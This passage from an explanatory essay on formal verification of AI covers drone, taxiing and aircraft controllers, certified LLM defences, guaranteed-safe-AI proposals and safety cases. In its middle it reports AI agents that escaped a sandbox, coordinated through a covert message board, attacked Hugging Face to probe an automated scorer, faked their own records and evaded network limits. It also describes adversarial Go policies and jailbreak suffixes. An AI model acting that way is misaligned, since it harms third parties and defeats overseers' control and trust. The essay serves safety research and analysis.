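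Verifiers can now run similar checks on other small controllers. In one competition task, a network steers a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers). The verifier must show that a quantity resembling energy keeps falling, which means the drone settles instead of drifting away. Two tools resolved all 80 cases, proving the property in 68 and finding violations in 12. The proofs cover a second network that imitates the drone's motion, so they apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

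### Taxiing by camera

Collision avoidance is easier to verify because the network's input is just five numbers, which other equipment supplies. A system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera has to get its numbers from images. The requirement is still simple (stay on the taxiway), but nobody can specify which images the camera might take from a given position.

One solution is to train a generator, a second network that draws the runway picture for a given position and heading. The generator and the controller together form one network whose four inputs are the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers that represent everything else that changes the view. A verifier can then consider whole ranges of positions. In the 2026 competition, several tools proved for 59 of 60 such tasks that the steering stays close to a simpler formula, and found a violation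 in the other. Engineers could then use the formula to analyse the aircraft's path. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, which may not include a wet taxiway at dusk, for example.

In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) avoided modelling the images by replacing the camera and its network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of mistake, measured on a representative set of images. With hypothetical numbers, the table might show that when the aircraft is left of the centre line, the network reports "left" 95% of the time, "centre" 4% and "right" 1%. A program can combine this table with a model of the steering to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

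The calculation is exact, but the numbers it starts from are test results. If the test pictures show only dry taxiways in daylight, the proof covers only those conditions, and the earlier concern about unfamiliar conditions remains. Păsăreanu and colleagues also treat mistakes as random, which suits natural errors better than an attacker who causes the same mistake every time.

Păsăreanu's group used local checks of the network as guards while the system was running. The system did not rely on readings that failed the check, which made it safer as a whole in the group's analysis. This is probably the clearest example of robustness work contributing to the safety of a complete system, although the system was experimental. Păsăreanu is also a co-author of Mangal's defence of certification, which cites work of this kind.

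Tools can directly verify the effect of camera movement only on a very small scale. In the competition's MetaRoom tasks, a camera in a room shifts or turns slightly, and the classifier must still recognise the object in front of it. The inputs therefore vary through physical movement, as critics of norm balls had wanted. The designers compute the darkest and lightest value each pixel can take during the movement and give the verifier these ranges. Tools proved the classifier robust in 93 of the 100 tasks, but typical movements were only 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, far less than the vibration of any vehicle.

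### Regulators and users

Aircraft manufacturers are natural customers for verification because they need an authority's approval before an aircraft may fly. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, gave the competition three networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical component will last. One requirement is that the estimate moves in the expected direction when a sensor reading changes. Seven tools settled all 62 tasks, proving 45 and finding violations in 17. The company's engineers say that safety-critical products need high-assurance methods to win approval, and that they wanted to bring researchers closer to the industry.

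The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), which used an estimator of this kind to explore how proofs could support the approval of machine-learning components. EASA's 2024 guidance treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence about a network's stability and robustness, alongside testing and control of the training data. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes starting with lower-risk uses and separates networks that stay fixed in service from those that keep learning. The roadmap is a plan for developing guidance and sets no technical standard that a certificate could meet.

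There seems to be no public example of an aviation authority approving a product because of a proof about a neural network. The ACAS Xu networks were a research prototype, the taxiing system was experimental, and the component estimators mainly help schedule maintenance.

This supports the remark by Mangal and colleagues that certified defences are "not widely adopted", though they made it in 2023 without a survey, and companies may use verifiers without announcing it. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and the engineering software maker MathWorks, paid for the 2026 competition's computing, which suggests some commercial interest but doesn't show that either relies on certificates.

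Mangal and colleagues also observe that companies are willing to use models they know to be vulnerable, so there may be little demand for a guarantee that reduces accuracy. Cullen and colleagues add that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. Researchers have no good way to choose a norm and budget for a camera on a taxiing aircraft, but an engineer could choose them for the component estimator, since each sensor's data sheet lists its permitted error.

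## What verification can say about language models and autonomous agents

The networks that verifiers handle well take a few numbers and return one answer, but a language model takes text of almost any length. An agent built on one runs programs, reads the results and acts again, sometimes for days. Kohli and colleagues' most compelling argument for verification was about agents, so it matters whether proofs could have prevented the failures that agents have had.

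### Ring-shaped groups in Go

KataGo plays the board game Go better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program doesn't play Go well by ordinary standards, but it steers the game into positions where KataGo makes a serious blunder. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that it hadn't been trained against, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer. One of the researchers was Stuart Russell, who had called for strong guarantees about autonomous systems in a 2016 article.

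In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the best-known attack, KataGo connects its stones into a ring and doesn't react to its opponent surrounding the ring until it is too late to save the stones.

KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by adding such positions to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers' attacker, after further training against the December 2023 version, won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attacker and from another that makes KataGo give away two stones. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which makes KataGo build a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of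 search per move. The extra training made the attack harder, since 56% is well below 97%, but a program that plays Go badly should not beat KataGo at all.

A norm-ball certificate would not have ruled out any of these defeats. Suppose the network receives the board as a grid of zeros and ones that mark where the stones are. Adding a stone changes an entry from 0 to 1, the largest possible change under the l-infinity norm. A ball with a radius below 1 therefore contains only one real board, the original, and the certificate gives no information about any other position. If the verifier instead counts changed points (the l0 norm), a ball that allows two changes contains about 260,000 other boards. But the certificate would then require the program to choose the same move on all of them, and such a program would play terribly because a single stone often decides whether a group survives.

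Go also shows that specifying what people want is not the only difficulty in proving things about agents. The rules describe the game's world completely, and winning is an exact specification. But there are about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, and no verifier comes close to proving that KataGo never loses a game it could have won.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a target program and must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", to prove it has broken in. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment without internet access.

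OpenAI let outside investigators examine what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

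According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the repository and found login credentials that other people had left exposed. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the company's production machines and download four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, about a week after the main attack.

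Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in an unintended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they computed. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board still joined in, because they thought the research would help the group.

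METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long records to read and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also had no access to the main model involved. The number of participants and the general sequence of events in METR's account seem secure, but the claim about motive rests on what the participating agents wrote as they worked.

Certificates about small input changes don't apply here, because nobody had changed an input. The agents read genuine files and error messages and acted on them competently. A model completely unaffected by typos and synonym substitutions could have joined the attack just as easily.

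Proofs about the software around the agents are more promising. A proof that the repository passed only approved traffic would have ruled out the flaw that let other traffic through. Such a proof is ordinary software verification, like that of the seL4 kernel, and doesn't require understanding the model. But it would not have stopped the messages, because the software could have met its specification and still carried them. As METR points out, the repository's makers did not explicitly design it to keep users apart. In May, agents had built an earlier message board with shared credentials from OpenAI, without exploiting any vulnerability.

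A designer who wanted to rule out the message board would need a different property, which computer scientists call non-interference. If O<sub>B</sub>(a) is everything that agent B can observe when agent A does a, the requirement is

$$\text{for all } a,a',\quad O_B(a)=O_B(a').$$

This property closely resembles local robustness, since both require something to stay constant while something else varies. Here, though, a ranges over everything A could do, with no perturbation budget. The property is also hard to satisfy. For example, a repository that saves time by keeping copies of what its users download will reveal one agent's downloads to the others, which is how the agents first noticed each other.

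Later events suggest that testing and repair will not solve the problem quickly. In September 2026, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pattern is much like the one in Go, where each repair held until something searched for a way around it.

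### Why the method does not carry over

A verifier for images can rely on the fact that a small enough change to the pixels never alters what a picture shows, but text has no comparable measure of distance. Removing one word from "Do not delete the files" reverses the instruction, whereas "Email Sam the draft" and "The draft should go to Sam by email" are worded differently but ask for the same thing. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using lists of synonyms and typing errors, but these cover only a small set of changes chosen in advance. One can also define a norm ball around the vectors that represent words inside the model, but most points in it correspond to no text that anybody could type.

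The condition on the output is also a problem. A classifier should give the same label for the same object, but a language model can answer a question well in thousands of ways, and one new fact may completely change the right action for an agent. People therefore want the model to stay within a range of acceptable behaviour rather than produce a constant output, and verification requires a formula for that range.

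The text of an action often doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. A command that breaks into the assigned target does what the task in ExploitGym requires, but running the same command on Hugging Face's servers is a crime. The difference is who owns the machine and what they have agreed to. A property of the network's inputs and outputs doesn't include these facts unless someone has written them into the model of the environment.

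The risk of harm also grows with the number of actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and the chance that any of them causes a disaster must stay below 0.1%. A designer who doesn't know how the failures are related has to keep the failure probability of each action to about one in ten million. Failures can also spread between agents. Once some of OpenAI's agents had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others copied them. A sequence of actions can do damage even if each action, such as writing or reading a note in a shared folder, is harmless on its own.

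When a verifier follows an agent through time, uncertainty grows because each output affects the next input. If the verifier's bounds widen by 10% at every step, they are about 117 times as wide after 50 steps, and an initial uncertainty of 0.01 has grown to more than 1. The bounds for collision avoidance stayed useful partly because encounters are short and the motion of two aircraft is simple.

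Large language models are also harder to verify because of their size. They have thousands of times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verification contest, and their architecture makes the bounds looser. The attention layers in a transformer multiply together quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, its square is between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1. An interval verifier makes this kind of error at each such multiplication and passes the result on to the next layer. There are also too many inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces (called tokens), an attacker can choose among 10<sup>100</sup> different 20-token endings.

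### What researchers have certified for language models

Researchers have nevertheless produced certificates for large language models, mostly by proving properties of a simpler procedure wrapped around the model rather than of the model itself.

Attackers had found that they could get harmful requests past a safety filter by adding a string of apparent nonsense to the end. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defense that erases tokens from the end of a request one at a time and runs the filter on the full request and each shortened version. The system refuses the request if the filter flags any version. If the attacker adds at most 20 tokens and the system erases up to 20, one of the 21 versions is the original request, so the system catches the altered request whenever the filter would have caught the original.

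The proof takes two lines and does not depend on the language model's size. The guarantee still carries over every mistake the filter makes, much as an image certificate can protect a wrong label, and a harmless request has 21 chances to set off a false alarm. The method also needs far more computation if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 100-token request with up to three insertions in unknown places, the filter has to check 166,751 versions.

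A certificate from 2025 has no limit on how far an attacker can change the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that!*, wanted to guarantee that a model with a narrow job, such as customer support, would almost never produce text about anything else. They train a second, small model only on text from the permitted subject. The large model proposes an answer y to the prompt x, and the system releases it only if the small model doesn't find it too surprising. In a simplified version, with L(y|x) for the large model's probability of the answer and G(y) for the small one's, the rule is L(y|x) ≤ c·G(y). If the system makes up to T attempts before giving up, then for every possible prompt

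$$P(\text{system outputs } y \mid x)\;\le\; T\,c\,G(y).$$

This is because, on each attempt, the system proposes y with probability L(y|x) and releases it only when that probability is at most c·G(y). The small model is never given the prompt, so c·G(y) does not depend on it, and the limit holds whatever an attacker writes. If G(y) is 10<sup>−40</sup>, c is 10<sup>10</sup> and T is 5, the system will output y with a probability of at most 5 × 10<sup>−30</sup>.

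This is a worst-case guarantee about generated text, and it's more relevant to misuse than any norm-ball guarantee. It is much weaker for a whole category of answers, because limiting the chance of any harmful answer means adding up G(y) over all of them. With the numbers above, the result is useful only if the small model gives all harmful text together a probability well below one in 50 billion. The constant c also can't be very small, because a model that has read the question is much better at predicting the answer than one that hasn't. The method also depends on a narrow subject. OpenAI's agents were tasked with breaking into software, and the commands they used against Hugging Face were well within that subject.

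Other certificates are statistical. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) draws prompts at random from a stated distribution and bounds, at a chosen confidence level, how often the model gives a biased answer. If all 50 sampled answers are acceptable, one can be 95% confident that at least 94% of answers to prompts from that distribution are acceptable. Anyone can apply this method to a commercial model of any size without seeing its weights. But it is a careful form of testing, and it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately searches for any prompts that produce unacceptable answers.

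None of these methods proves anything about the large model's internal computation. The guarantee comes from the wrapper, so these methods can only certify properties that a wrapper can enforce.

### Worst cases and models of the world

People who worry about advanced AI have usually wanted more than a filter. Paul Christiano argued in *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* (2018) that good average behaviour is not enough for a powerful system, because one catastrophic failure might do irreversible damage. He discussed three ways to improve worst-case performance: adversarial training, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and verification.

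Christiano also distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, from malign failures, in which it continues to act competently but towards a goal that nobody intended. He thought benign failures couldn't be eliminated entirely and didn't need to be, but he hoped malign ones might be avoidable even in the worst case.

This distinction between benign and malign failures weakens the case for norm-ball certificates as a contribution to long-term safety. A network that mistakes a sloth for a race car fails benignly, as does KataGo when it loses its ring of stones. The agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, were skilful and persistent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which is close to what Christiano meant by malign. Ruling out such failures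 is in one way a more modest aim than making a model correct on every input, because it allows harmless mistakes. But someone still has to define "harmful" precisely enough for a verifier to use.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to explain how verification could work for language models and autonomous agents. The proposal requires three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The resulting guarantee covers the system's effects on its surroundings, which a norm-ball certificate does not.

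The specification can be a probability. One form that Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limits how much more likely harm becomes if the system acts than if it does nothing. If W is the world model and δ the increase that people are willing to accept, the verifier has to prove

$$P_W(\text{harm}\mid\text{system acts})-P_W(\text{harm}\mid\text{system does nothing})\;\le\;\delta.$$

For a system that schedules power stations, the model might estimate the chance of a blackout tomorrow as 0.30% under the existing schedule and 0.31% under the proposed one. If δ is 0.02 percentage points, the proposed schedule passes.

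This approach handles the size of modern models by removing the need to verify them directly. The large model proposes a schedule, a program or a small controller, together with evidence that the proposal is safe, and a much simpler program checks the evidence. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking it is quick. A bad proposal should fail the check even if the large model is unreliable or hostile. Ammann describes a version for equipment that runs continuously, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller certified as one system. The backup takes over if necessary.

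Andrew Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a verifier could deduce how a new molecule will affect the human body. Even with such rules, a verifier would need far more data about the present state of the world than anyone can collect. Dickson thought engineers had understood these limits for decades, and he did not expect AI to remove them soon. He concluded that people should be very sceptical of promises that verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major threats.

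One can put a number on part of this objection. Suppose the world model's probability of harm may be wrong by as much as η, whether or not the system acts. The true increase in risk could then be as high as

$$\delta+2\eta.$$

Suppose a verifier proves that a system adds at most a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster (δ), but each of the model's probabilities may be off by one in a thousand (η). The real added risk is then only guaranteed to be at most about one in 500. A better verifier can reduce δ but not η, which only experiments can reduce, and there may be almost no data on a rare disaster.

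Supporters have a partial answer. The proposal promised a proof relative to a model that people can inspect and criticise, not certainty about reality. Ammann's thesis doesn't discuss Dickson by name, but several of its aims bear on what he wrote. The mathematical language is meant to represent situations with unknown probabilities as well as known ones, so that a model can allow for a range of possibilities where the science is incomplete. A monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and raise an alarm if they diverge.

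This kind of caution has a drawback that Seshia and colleagues described for cars. If a model allows for too much, nearly every plan looks unsafe. A monitor helps only if there's time to act on the alarm, which is plausible for a power grid and much less so for a released pathogen. Dickson seems right about threats that work through biology or persuasion. His argument is weaker for well-understood machinery, and weaker still for software, because the system being protected is itself a set of exact rules.

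### Safeguarded AI after its change of course

The main test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of speculative research. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals against a mathematical model. The programme was to demonstrate this in valuable applications and so help build international agreement that powerful AI should be used only in this way.

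That plan has changed a great deal. In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. The £18 million for this work went to the mathematical toolkit instead. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. He had also come to think it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the revised thesis of May 2026: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

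The toolkit is now meant to let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects that share £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The agency dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical equipment, but existing projects of that kind, including one on medicine supply chains, will run to their scheduled end. The programme finishes at the end of 2027.

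ARIA gives reasons other than Dickson's objections for moving the programme from the physical world towards software. It had hoped that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and considers that hope disproved. It also says that cyberattacks are an urgent problem and that results come faster in software than in power grids. Still, the programme has moved into the area where Dickson's objections are weakest. Its managers can cite an earlier American project in which attackers hired to test systems built on verified components, including seL4 on a helicopter, failed to break them.

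Proofs also have an advantage over tests when AI does the work. Dalrymple notes that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case. ExploitGym's agents spent days trying to fool an automated scorer, and a small, well-studied proof checker would give such agents far less to attack.

They could still exploit a bad specification, as the robot did when it flipped the Lego block. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, people will increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Part of the toolkit would help people examine these by searching for edge cases and hidden assumptions, and would help different groups agree on how much risk is acceptable. She leaves open how much the approach depends on the AI agents themselves being aligned and reliable, and whether people can count on steering the best models through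 2030.

The most active programme of proof for AI safety now mostly verifies what AI produces and the software around it. It also covers systems that contain neural networks, such as a learned controller for a power grid. It draws more on the seL4 tradition than on the work on norm balls, although it can use bounds on small networks.

### What the laboratories rely on

Formal verification has a small place in the laboratories' own plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) describes the plan at Google DeepMind, where Kohli's group had worked. Against misalignment, it proposes that developers train the model well, with help from AI in judging its behaviour, and also monitor it and restrict its access in case the training fails. The paper's summary adds interpretability, uncertainty estimates and safer designs as supporting techniques,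 but not formal verification. It does include robustness, in the form of training on difficult cases, so the testing and training parts of the 2019 programme have had a clearer influence than the part on proof.

The paper also discusses how such measures could fit together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used them. A proof can be part of a safety case, and the full argument would make clear how little the proof covers by itself. To show that an agent can't reach the internet, for instance, a developer might combine a proof about a firewall with evidence that the firewall is installed correctly and that no other connection exists.

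OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases after the summer's incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and error) on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

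The guidelines are about process and ordinary engineering. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists cleaning up training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, attacking the sandboxes with partly trained models to find gaps, and keeping records that agents can't alter. The last measure addresses a problem METR found in its data, where about 7% of the agents had faked parts of their own records. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, adds that a member of another team must write a dissenting report on each safety case, that every senior reviewer has a veto, and that training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alarm in time. None of the measures in either account is a mathematical proof, and they cover only this stage of training, not the model's release or use.

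By November OpenAI was putting some of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, while teams of its strongest models try to break out. Each layer is meant to stop what the others miss, because the July incident had shown that sandboxes alone are not enough. Kohli's group recommended this kind of testing by determined attack for agents in 2019, but the attackers are now much stronger. As usual with such tests, one failed attack proves little about whether the next will fail.

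OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. It's hard to see how any existing verifier could have found this, since nobody has expressed deception or exceeding one's authority as a formula. The commentator thezvi thought OpenAI's safety cases would be a large improvement if the company really carried them out, but wasn't sure they would be enough.

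The latest proposal asks companies to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants to judge capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and wants the first test to be whether people can still monitor what the model does. The published figures for prediction come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders can't check them. A formal certificate would be easier to check, because anyone with the right program can verify a proof without trusting the company that produced it. But the company would first need to define mathematically what it means for people to be able to monitor a model.
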